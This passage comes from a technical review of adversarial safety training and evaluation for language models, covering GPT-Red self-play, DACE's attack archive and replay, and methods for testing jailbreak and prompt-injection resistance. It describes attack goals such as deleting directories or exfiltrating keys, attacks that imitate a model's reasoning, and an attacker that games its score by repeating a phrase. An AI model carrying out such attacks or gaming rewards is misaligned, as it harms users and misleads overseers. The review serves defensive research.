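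Some of that near-perfect rate may come from over-refusal. The tuned model kept its scores on six general benchmarks, but those only test knowledge and reasoning. One of the published attack prompts asks whether it is wrong to dislike people of another race, which a good assistant should answer. The prompts shown are also undisguised questions, so the results are better evidence that the method covers many harmful topics than that it resists many attack techniques.

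### OpenAI's self-play

GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues described in July 2026, is OpenAI's trained attacker. It took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. It trains by self-play, meaning that attacker and defenders learn from playing against each other:

1. The program picks a task, with its conversation and files, and one of several defender models.
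2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the output of a tool, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender delete a directory or send a secret key to an outside address.
3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, studies the responses and submits a final version. The program discards the defender's responses to the drafts.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that a real attacker could not carry out, and these earn nothing.
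5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with the task from that point.
6. The attacker earns a reward for reaching its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Wallace and colleagues studied the resulting order of attacks in a smaller run, using conflicts between system and user messages from Guo and colleagues' dataset. The attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. Simple attempts to override the system message appeared early, and stronger, more complex attacks followed only later. These later attacks included text that imitates the defender's reasoning so that the defender continues from it.

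The defender's progress may be only part of the reason for this order. Complex attacks are harder to write, so an attacker might take longer to discover them even if the defender never changed. Training an attacker against a frozen defender and recording when each strategy first appears would separate the two causes.

### Frozen and trained attackers

Wallace and colleagues used the same small set-up for the most direct test of whether training the attacker alongside the defender is worth the effort. They trained defenders against three attackers: a frozen model that wrote attacks from a prompt, a frozen model that could also query the defender and refine its drafts, and a model that learned by self-play. On held-out direct prompt injections, the defender trained by self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

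The frozen model with queries already adapts each attack to the current defender, so self-play's advantage comes from what the attacker learned between attacks. That learning takes extra computation, and a developer with a small budget might do better to use that computation for more searches. *MixAT*'s earlier comparison of stored and freshly generated attacks supports a weaker conclusion, that attacks should at least be updated as the defender changes.

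Training only one side also produced worse attackers. Attackers trained against a fixed defender became good at beating it but did worse against other defenders, and they were more likely to settle on one strategy. Tava's frozen-defender run narrowed in a similar way. In self-play, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, so the attacker did not seem to lose old skills as it gained new ones.

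Self-play against a single defender also often collapsed, with the attacker settling on a narrow class of strategies. Wallace and colleagues got more variety by including many defenders with different strengths. For example, pattern A might work 90 per cent of the time on defender X and 10 per cent on defender Y, while pattern B does the reverse. If the attacker meets both defenders equally often, it succeeds half the time by always using one pattern. It succeeds 90 per cent of the time if it tests which defender it faces and chooses the pattern to match, so it earns more reward by keeping both.

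To check whether attackers learn to do this, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tested the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. Many of the attacks did not transfer well. A developer training only one defender could get some of this variety in defenders from older versions of the same model, with little extra work.

### Training on weaker attacks and testing on stronger ones

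OpenAI trained GPT-5.6, the model it wanted to protect, on a set of GPT-Red's attacks mixed with ordinary tasks. GPT-5.6 was not a defender in GPT-Red's self-play. Earlier versions of the attacker had supplied training attacks since GPT-5.2, so the loop between attacker and defender also runs across generations of models.

Wallace and colleagues trained on the weaker half of these attacks and tested on the stronger half, which checks whether resistance to weak attacks carries over to strong ones. If four attacks succeed 5, 20, 60 and 90 per cent of the time, the model trains on the first two and is tested on the other two. This split would be a poor training schedule because it withholds the 60 per cent attack, which has the highest learnability.

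They also withheld one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all agentic coding tasks, in which the model uses tools to work on software. GPT-5.6 learned to resist more than half of the attacks in each held-out set, including the stronger half, and 89 per cent in the best case. The strong attacks were selected because they worked on a particular defender, so some might have failed against any other model.

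A test with new attacks avoids that problem. GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a 2025 public competition on indirect prompt injection. It could query the model and refine its draft attacks, but it succeeded in less than 4 per cent of attempts. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from that competition. It resisted 95.9 per cent of attacks that imitate the model's reasoning, compared with 5.2 per cent for GPT-5.1, whose substantial robustness training included no attacks from a strong automated attacker.

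Other changes made over several generations may explain part of the gap between those two models. The adaptive test used GPT-Red, which had also supplied the training data, so the test may have missed weaknesses that GPT-Red never finds. The human attacks are independent of GPT-Red, but people wrote them before GPT-5.6 existed, so they could not adapt them to it.

Most of this evidence concerns text prompt injections. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images, attacks spread over several turns, and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. The figures above may not hold for those attacks.

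### What the defender forgets

When the attacker moves on to new attacks, the defender stops practising against the old ones. Training on the new attacks can then undo its resistance to the old ones, as happened with Cai and colleagues' image classifier. In principle, the attacker should return to an old pattern as soon as it works again, but if it now writes that pattern only once in 10,000 attempts, it will rarely try it.

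The attacker can also get worse during training. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC's attacker against four models it had not trained against. Its attacks succeeded 43.9 per cent of the time after 150 steps but only 14.3 per cent after 300, compared with 33.5 per cent for an untrained attacker. So later in training, MAGIC's defender was practising against attacks that had become weak in general, and their low success rate would have looked like progress.

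Yu and colleagues define forgetting between steps t₀ and t as

$$F(t_0,t)=\text{mean}_{x\in H_{t_0}}\bigl[a_t(x)-a_{t_0}(x)\bigr],$$

where H_t₀ is the set of attacks that worked at step t₀ and a_t(x) is the success rate of attack x at step t. This definition misses much of the problem, because every attack in the set was already working at the start. Suppose one succeeded 90 per cent of the time at step 100, 10 per cent at step 150 and 60 per cent at step 300. The defender has clearly lost resistance since step 150, yet F between steps 100 and 300 is −0.3. Comparing the current rate with the lowest rate since step 100 gives a loss of 0.5, which is what a developer needs to know.

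### DACE's coverage reward

DACE is designed to keep attacks varied while giving the defender continued practice. In each of its ten rounds, the attacker trains for 15 steps against a frozen defender, and then the defender trains for 15 steps against a frozen attacker. Both models use an archive of up to 4,000 successful attacks. The archive also holds rewritten harmless requests that the defender wrongly refused, so replay can also counter over-refusal.

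The archive sorts attacks into 120 cells, one for each combination of 12 risk categories and 10 styles taken from Rainbow Teaming. If p_b is the share of stored attacks in cell b, the entropy H = −Σ p_b log p_b measures how evenly they are spread. An attack x earns a coverage reward for raising the entropy:

$$R_{\text{div}}(x)=\max\left(0,\;\frac{H(\text{archive with }x)-H(\text{archive})}{\max_b\bigl[H(\text{archive with one more in cell }b)-H(\text{archive})\bigr]}\right).$$

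If an archive has only three cells, holding 6, 3 and 1 attacks, its entropy is 0.898. Adding an attack to the smallest cell raises the entropy to 0.995, the largest possible gain, so that attack gets a coverage reward of 1. Adding one to the middle cell raises it to 0.916, for a reward of 0.19, and adding one to the largest cell lowers it, for no reward. Dividing by the largest gain is essential because one more attack barely changes the entropy of an archive of thousands. Attacks that fail get half the coverage reward.

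The attacker reports which cell (category and style) each of its rewrites belongs to, so it could label a common style as a rare one. Yu and colleagues checked one run by having a separate classifier label 4,000 rewrites at each of three points in training. The classifier agreed with the attacker on both category and style 94 to 96 per cent of the time, and attacks with disputed labels earned no more coverage reward than the others. This suggests that the attacker was not mislabelling attacks to gain reward in that run.

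### Deciding which attacks to replay

Each defender batch contains 64 new prompts and 32 from the archive. To choose those 32, DACE keeps two counts for every stored attack. The count s goes up by one if any of four responses to a replay is unsafe, and f goes up by one if all four are safe. A new attack starts with s = 1 and f = 0. The method describes its uncertainty about the attack's threat p, the chance that a replay produces at least one unsafe response, with a Beta distribution:

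$$p\sim\text{Beta}(1+s,\,1+f),\qquad \hat p=\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}.$$

At the start of each round, DACE multiplies both counts by 0.9, because old results are weaker evidence about the current defender. It then uses Thompson sampling to choose which attacks to replay, drawing one random value from each attack's distribution and taking the 32 attacks with the highest values. Attacks that keep working usually get high values, and attacks with few results sometimes do too. After a replay, DACE deletes an attack if its estimated threat is below 0.45 and its counts add up to more than 2.

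A new attack has an estimated threat of 2/3. At the start of the next round its counts shrink to 0.9 and 0. If the defender then gives four safe responses, the counts become 0.9 and 1, and the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+0.9}{2+0.9+1}=\frac{1.9}{3.9}\approx0.49.$$

The attack stays in the archive. In the next round, the counts shrink to 0.81 and 0.9. After four more safe responses, they become 0.81 and 1.9, the estimate falls to 1.81/4.71, or 0.38, and DACE deletes the attack. If one of those four had been unsafe, the counts would have been 1.81 and 0.9, and the estimate would have risen to 0.60.

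DACE deletes an attack that fails two replays, but two failures are weak evidence that the defender has mastered it. If the attack still works 20 per cent of the time, all four responses in a replay are safe with probability 0.8⁴, or 0.41, so the attack fails both replays about one time in six. If it works 5 per cent of the time, it fails both about two times in three. Yu and colleagues reply that the attacker will keep writing new attacks in the same cell because the cell remains part of the coverage reward. That helps with the general style of attack but may not bring back the particular trick.

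### DACE's results

The table gives the success rate of 2,000 jailbreak prompts from the public WildJailbreak dataset against versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Self-RedTeam is an earlier method in which one model plays both attacker and defender. Each of the three rows uses a different judge model. One of the judges, Qwen3Guard, also supplied the reward when Yu and colleagues trained DACE.

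| Judge | No extra training | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% | 6.8% |
| WildGuard | 86.3% | 56.8% | 46.7% | 25.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 40.1% | 26.2% | 25.7% |

DACE leads MAGIC by 13 points when scored by the judge used in training, 21 when scored by WildGuard and half a point when scored by GPT-4o. The defender is clearly much safer than the original, but the lead varies too much between judges to show how much DACE adds to MAGIC.

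The evidence for DACE is stronger on attacks that search against the finished defender. With GPT-4o as judge, PAIR's success rate on the Qwen model was 25.3 per cent after MAGIC and 17.8 per cent after DACE. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the rates were 20.9 and 7.2 per cent. All five automated attacks had their lowest success rates after DACE on each of the three models tested, although each figure comes from a single run.

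DACE trained only on single-turn attacks, and attacks spread over several turns of conversation remained a serious weakness. These eventually succeeded on 79.1 per cent of harmful requests against the Qwen model trained with DACE, compared with 85.4 per cent for MAGIC and 94.9 per cent without extra training.

### What replay contributes

Yu and colleagues trained the Qwen model two more times, once without replay and once without the coverage reward. For the middle three rows, they took up to 4,000 attacks stored around a given step and tried them on the final defender from the same run. The last row comes from 250 harmless requests that look suspicious.

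| | Full method | No replay | No coverage reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak success rate | 6.8% | 16.0% | 15.0% |
| Cells holding an attack at the end | 100% | 99.1% | 34.7% |
| Success of attacks from step 100 | 7.3% | 24.5% | 9.4% |
| Success of attacks from step 200 | 7.8% | 20.1% | 11.2% |
| Success of attacks from step 300 | 8.1% | 12.8% | 11.7% |
| Harmless requests answered | 94.0% | 90.0% | 92.4% |

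Without replay, the attacker stayed varied, but older attacks worked better on the final defender. With replay, an attack's age made almost no difference to how well it worked. Forgetting would produce this pattern, though the defender may never have learned to resist some of the old attacks. Testing those attacks on the defender at several points during training would show whether its resistance rose and then fell.

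How much replay helped also depended on which attacks were in the archive. Adding replay to a MAGIC-style attacker without the 120 cells reduced the WildJailbreak success rate by only 2.0 points, from 19.8 to 17.8 per cent, whereas removing replay from the full method raised the rate by 9.2 points. Repeating a narrow set of attacks apparently adds little to what the defender learns from new ones.

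These runs used one model and one random seed each. Yu and colleagues also never compared their selection rule with replaying stored attacks at random, so the experiment is better evidence for replay in general than for selecting attacks with Beta distributions and Thompson sampling. Random replay may do nearly as well. Replay takes fairly little extra computation, adding about 25 per cent to the number of responses generated in each round.

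### Threat and learnability

The most threatening attacks are not necessarily the most learnable. If each response is unsafe with probability *a*, the chance that at least one of four responses is unsafe is 1 − (1−*a*)⁴. The last column shows how often a group of four contains both safe and unsafe responses.

| *a* | Threat | Learnability, *a*(1−*a*) | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 19% |
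| 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 59% |
| 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 88% |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 34% |
| 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 8% |

The two measures rank attacks in the same order up to *a* = 0.5. Beyond that their rankings differ, and DACE ranks an attack that works 98 per cent of the time slightly above one that works half the time, although the second gives a mixed group 11 times as often. DACE's reward has separate parts for harm and for refusal, so a group of four unsafe responses can still contain some signal, but usually not much.

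Retaining resistance to old attacks is a separate goal. An attack that the defender has mastered has low threat and low learnability, but the defender might still forget how to resist it. DACE makes such attacks very unlikely to be replayed. In a full archive of 4,000 attacks with one recorded success each, an attack gets into a batch about once in 125 steps. After a single safe replay, its chance falls by a factor of more than 150, then gradually rises as the counts decay. Most replayed attacks would therefore be ones that the defender has not yet been seen to resist.

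A developer could record how many of the four responses were unsafe, instead of whether any were, so that the estimate tracks *a* itself. The program could then rank attacks by p(1−p), using the randomly drawn p, to favour the learnable ones. It could also fill perhaps 8 of the 32 places with random choices from a permanent store of the attacks DACE would delete. Over DACE's 150 defender steps, those 1,200 checks would test each attack in a store of 1,200 about once. Any attack that has started working again could go straight back into regular training.

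## Testing whether a schedule worked

The DACE experiments did not compare the method's replay rule with random replay, so they don't show how much the rule contributed. Similarly, a developer who changes the weights, the order and the replay rule all at once can't tell how much each change contributed, and even if the new model is safer, the schedule may not be the reason.

### Isolating the schedule

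The basic test is to train two copies of the same starting model, one with the schedule and the other with attacks drawn uniformly at random from the same pool. Both runs use the same update rule, learning rates, share of harmless tasks and total computation. That total includes generating any responses used only to measure success rates for the schedule, so if measurement takes a fifth of the scheduled run's computing time, the uniform run should use that time for extra training.

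Uniform sampling gives large families more weight than small ones, so a second baseline with equal weights for all families shows whether the schedule does better than simple rebalancing. A third run with fixed weights can show whether changing the weights during training helped. For example, if a schedule gave three families 20, 50 and 30 per cent of the training overall, the third run would use fixed weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If it does as well as the schedule, changing the weights over time added nothing.

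If the attacker trains alongside the defender, the two copies of the defender soon face different attacks, which makes them harder to compare. Training both copies on the same stored pool of attacks isolates the effect of the schedule. Giving each copy its own live attacker tests the whole system, which is closer to how the developer would use it.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two training methods in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. ThinkSafe fine-tunes a model on safe responses that it wrote beforehand. Their own method, OPSA, trains the model on responses it generates during training, with target probabilities for every token supplied by a frozen copy that is given safety instructions. Both methods used the same source of prompts, learning rate, batch size and number of passes. However, every training run used the same random seed.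 Fu and colleagues repeated their main safety tests three times, which averages out random variation in the responses but not in the training.

Several training seeds are necessary because results can vary widely between runs that differ only in their seed. Suppose the strongest attack family succeeds 17, 20, 23, 26 and 29 per cent of the time after five uniform runs, and 12, 15, 18, 21 and 24 per cent after five scheduled runs. The schedule lowers the average success rate by 5 points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from an increase of about 2 points to a reduction of about 12. With one run of each, the developer could have seen anything from a 17-point reduction to a 7-point increase.

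### Success rates for each family

An average over all attacks depends on how many attacks of each kind the test contains. Fu and colleagues tested their models with four kinds of attack on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The table gives success rates against an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| Attack | Attempts per request | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
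|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written templates | 339 | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Persuasive rewordings | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Prefill | 3 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 3 | 8.6% | 12.8% |
| Average over all attempts | | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Average over the four attacks | | 2.9% | 3.6% |

OPSA nearly halves the average success rate over all attempts, but 94 per cent of those attempts use human-written templates. PAIR, the most successful attack against both models, works more often after OPSA, by enough to raise the equal-weight average too. This rise could be chance, since PAIR succeeded on only about three more of the 159 requests and each model comes from one training run. A developer would want to repeat the training before choosing between the two models, but couldn't tell that from the overall average.

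Success rates often differ widely between attack families. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight openly available models with eleven attacks in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. On average, 18.65 per cent of responses under attack were unsafe, but the rate was 35.7 per cent for role-play and templates and 12.0 to 14.9 per cent for encodings, direct overrides and small changes to the text. A schedule's results should therefore include the success rate for every family and show which is highest.

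### Families left out of training

In a leave-one-family-out test, the developer removes one attack family from the pool, trains models on the rest under each schedule, and tests them on the missing family. The developer repeats this for every family. With eight families, two schedules and three seeds, the full test takes 48 training runs. The developer can reduce the number of runs by doing this for only two or three families that differ greatly from the rest.

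Closely related attack families have to be held out of training together. Removing TAP but keeping PAIR would be an easy test, because both use a second model to refine readable prompts. The held-out families also have to be excluded from the measurements that set the schedule's weights, or the schedule will adapt to them indirectly.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) used this procedure on AdvGuard, a program that detects attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98 per cent of attacks from the families left out of training, with no false alarms. This is weak evidence about safety-trained models, because AdvGuard works partly by detecting series of similar queries, and its near-perfect score may just mean that the left-out families share this obvious feature with the families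 in training.

Results on attack families left out of training should be reported with the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests. In the experiment by Obidov and colleagues, training on plain harmful requests worked almost as well as training on three attack families. The model trained on plain requests refused 10.3 per cent of harmless requests and the other refused 10.1 per cent, so the first model's result did not come from refusing many more of them.

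### Refusals and general ability

Combining safety and over-refusal into one score can hide a serious loss of usefulness. On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, OPSA had a composite safety score of 92.9, compared with 89.9 for ThinkSafe. But OPSA refused 20.8 per cent of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, while ThinkSafe refused 7.6 per cent and the original model refused none. OPSA still scored higher because its reduction in harmful responses outweighed the added refusals. Testing over-refusal only on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, could also have missed the problem, because OPSA refused just 2.9 per cent of them.

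Some defenders learn to refuse any request written in an attack format. Three of the eight models that Maple and colleagues tested gave fewer unsafe responses to attacks than to the same requests in plain form. The models may have recognised the attack formats, failed to understand the disguised requests, or given answers that the judge misread. To find out, a developer can put harmless requests into the same formats. A defender that refuses them has learned to refuse the format, and one that answers a different question has probably not understood the request.

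Testing general ability requires two comparisons, one with the uniform baseline and one with the model before safety training. A 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 51.7 per cent on five reasoning and programming tests before safety training, 44.3 per cent after ThinkSafe and 48.0 per cent after OPSA. OPSA beat ThinkSafe, its baseline, by 3.7 points, but the model still scored 3.7 points lower than it had originally.

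### Errors by the judge

A schedule can appear to change a model's safety when it has only changed the style of the responses. If a judge catches a share *t* of unsafe responses and wrongly flags a share *f* of safe ones, the average measured success rate is

$$a_{\text{measured}}=t\,a+f\,(1-a).$$

Suppose attacks succeed against each of two defenders 10 per cent of the time, and the judge catches 90 per cent of the unsafe responses from each. One defender gives short refusals, and the judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of them as unsafe. The other explains its refusals at length, and the judge wrongly flags 8 per cent. The measured attack success rates are then 10.8 and 16.2 per cent.

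A judge can be equally accurate on two equally unsafe systems and still make one look safer than the other. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example in which a judge is 80 per cent accurate on both systems but gives them attack success rates of 60 and 46 per cent. They recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and attack method.

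A judge's error rates on one set of responses may not apply to another. On a human-labelled sample, Maple and colleagues' judge flagged 37.9 per cent of safe responses as unsafe. At that rate, the measured unsafe rate on the whole benchmark would have been at least 37.9 per cent, but it was 18.65 per cent, so the judge must have made this mistake much less often on the benchmark as a whole. A developer should have people label some responses from each schedule's own test, including some from every attack family.

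### Why fixed test sets mislead

Stored attacks cannot adapt to a new defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Three of the defences added or repeated instructions, three trained the model on attacks, four used a separate filter, and two relied on information hidden from the attacker. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the adaptive attack they expected to work best, using gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search or human testers. Success rates rose above 90 per cent for most of the defences.

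All three trained defences failed. Meta-SecAlign, the template-trained defence against injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2 per cent on the stored attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, but an adaptive search succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Attacks trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in every case tested against StruQ, another defence against injections, and Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks.

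People did even better than the automated search. More than 500 competed for $20,000 in prizes, and together they broke every scenario. The search succeeded 69 per cent of the time on a selected subset of scenarios.

The experiments show that these defences can fail, but not how often they would fail against an ordinary attacker, because the attackers had large computing budgets and some had a description of the defence. The percentages come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues blame training on fixed or weak attacks, and point out that image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when training kept optimising new attacks. Their results are therefore a stronger objection to training on a fixed pool of attacks than to training against an attacker that keeps optimising new ones.

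To compare two schedules, a developer should run a new search for attacks against each finished defender, with the same budget. The attacker should know which attack families each schedule gave the least weight, since the defender may be weakest there. Holding back stronger attacks for the test, as Wallace and colleagues did with GPT-Red's stronger half, makes a fixed test harder, but the attacks still don't adapt to the defender. Somebody also has to read the successful attacks, because some may only exploit the scoring. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker learned to earn a high score by repeating a phrase until the model was likely to echo it.

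### One attempt or many

Fu and colleagues report the mean success rate and also success within N attempts, which is the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts works. The table gives both measures for some of their models, with ThinkSafe's figure first and OPSA's second.

| Model and attack | Mean success | Success within N attempts | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 8B, human-written templates | 1.4% → 0.7% | 90.6% → 61.6% | 339 |
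| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, human-written templates | 26.1% → 31.5% | 100% → 96.9% | 339 |
| Qwen 0.6B, persuasive rewordings | 5.0% → 6.1% | 28.9% → 27.0% | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, persuasive rewordings | 7.5% → 7.3% | 35.8% → 37.7% | 15 |

The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model has a mean of only 0.7 per cent, but somebody who tried all the templates three times would still succeed with 98 of the 159 requests. In the other three rows, which method is better depends on the measure, although the differences in the last two rows are small.

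The second measure depends on how successes are spread over requests. If every attempt against the Qwen model trained with OPSA had the same 0.7 per cent chance of success, at least one of 339 independent attempts would succeed for about 91 per cent of requests. The actual figure was 61.6 per cent, so the successes were concentrated on some of the requests. Developers therefore have to measure success within N attempts instead of calculating it from the mean success rate.

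N can also be misleading. Fu and colleagues give N = 3 for PAIR, but this is the number of responses to one finished prompt. The search for that prompt had already used 20 parallel streams of up to three steps each.

Comparing a single attempt with the best of many is a common mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported success rates of 89 per cent for a new jailbreak, using the best of 392 responses to each request, and 31 per cent for GCG, using one response. In their own test, they gave a small Llama 2 model plain harmful requests 50 times each with very random sampling, and 83 per cent of the requests succeeded at least once. A comparison of two schedules should therefore use the same number of attempts and the same sampling settings for both.

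### What an attack costs

One step of a gradient attack can take over a hundred times as much computation as trying a ready-made template, but counting attempts gives both the same weight. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead count the arithmetic operations an attack uses. They plot the share of requests on which the attack succeeds against the average number of operations per request and note where the curve reaches 50 per cent.

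One study compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version that had extra safety training by reinforcement learning. The attacks made up to ten attempts on each of 200 HarmBench requests. Each table cell lists the ordinary model's result first.

| Attack | Trillions of operations for 50% success | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 21.2 → 24.5 | 86% → 83% |
| PAIR | 31.3 → 44.8 | 98% → 75% |
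| GCG | not reached → 189.0 | 36% → 67% |

Safety training made PAIR considerably more expensive but raised the cost of the templates by only 16 per cent, and an attacker who wants to succeed on half of the requests would use the templates. GCG became more effective. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training covered attacks in ordinary language, while GCG searches for unusual strings.

The effect also varied by type of harm. Under the template attack, the safety-trained model became much harder to exploit for harassment and general harm. For cybercrime and illegal activities, the attacker got more success per unit of computation than against the ordinary model. The computation needed to reach 50 per cent success on the safety-trained model differed about fivefold between categories. Ehghaghi and colleagues think uneven training data is the likely cause, since some types of harm have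 over three times as many examples as others in safety datasets.

These category results come from one pair of models and an average of 33 requests per category. In the Egida experiments, success varied little by topic, so the pattern may not be general. The pattern is still a good reason to break down a schedule's results by harm as well as by technique, particularly if the schedule sets weights only by technique.

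Later training can also change the result. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested successive versions of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model. Templates succeeded on 50 per cent of requests after supervised fine-tuning, 67 per cent after preference training and 90 per cent after a final stage of reinforcement learning. If adversarial training is not the last stage, the developer has to repeat the tests on the version that people will use.

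### How many attempts a test needs

A test with no successes does not show that the success rate is zero. If an attack has a true success rate of *a*, it fails *n* independent times in a row with probability (1−*a*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the test cannot rule out with 95 per cent confidence:

$$a_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 160 attempts, the limit is 1.85 per cent. Reducing the limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 failures in a row.

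Repeated attempts on the same request may add little information, so adding new requests is usually more informative. OPSA's result of zero for prefill attacks on the larger Qwen model comes from three responses to each of 159 requests. The 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the true rate would be about 0.6 per cent if all 477 responses were independent, but 1.9 per cent if the three responses to a request always had the same outcome.

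When there are no successes, the standard formula √(*a*(1−*a*)/*n*) gives an error of zero, so the usual error bars are no help. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such formulas usually understate the uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in one case with ten observations, the standard interval contained the true value only 40 per cent of the time. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, which most statistical software can calculate, remained accurate.

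Comparing two schedules takes more data than testing one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 10 to 5 per cent, a developer needs about 430 independent attempts per family for each schedule. With 40 requests, as in the tests of WARDEN by Zhang and colleagues, the same fall would be from four successful requests to two.

Picking out the worst family adds another error. If ten families each have a true success rate of 10 per cent and each gets 100 attempts, the highest measured rate will average about 15 per cent. Retesting the apparent worst family with new attacks removes this bias.

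### Warning signs during training

Regular measurements can reveal some problems before the final test. A single bad result is often noise, so the developer should measure again before changing the schedule. A set of attacks that has influenced the schedule no longer gives an independent result, so the developer should leave it out of the final test.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Adjustment to try |
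|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the same request become more alike | The attacker's reward favours whichever pattern works most often | Ask for specific techniques, reward novelty in successful attacks, or restart the attacker from its original parameters |
| One family's success rate stays high while the others fall | The defender produces too few safe responses to learn from, or the targets or judge are wrong | Check the examples and the judge first, then add demonstrations or weaker versions of the attack; limit the family's weight until it improves |
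| Old attacks start working again | Training on newer attacks has weakened earlier resistance | Replay random old attacks in every batch and raise the minimum weight of the affected families |
| The defender refuses more harmless requests | Refusing earns too much reward, or the defender has learned to refuse certain formats | Give harmless tasks more weight, include harmless requests in attack formats, and correct examples that wrongly reward refusal |
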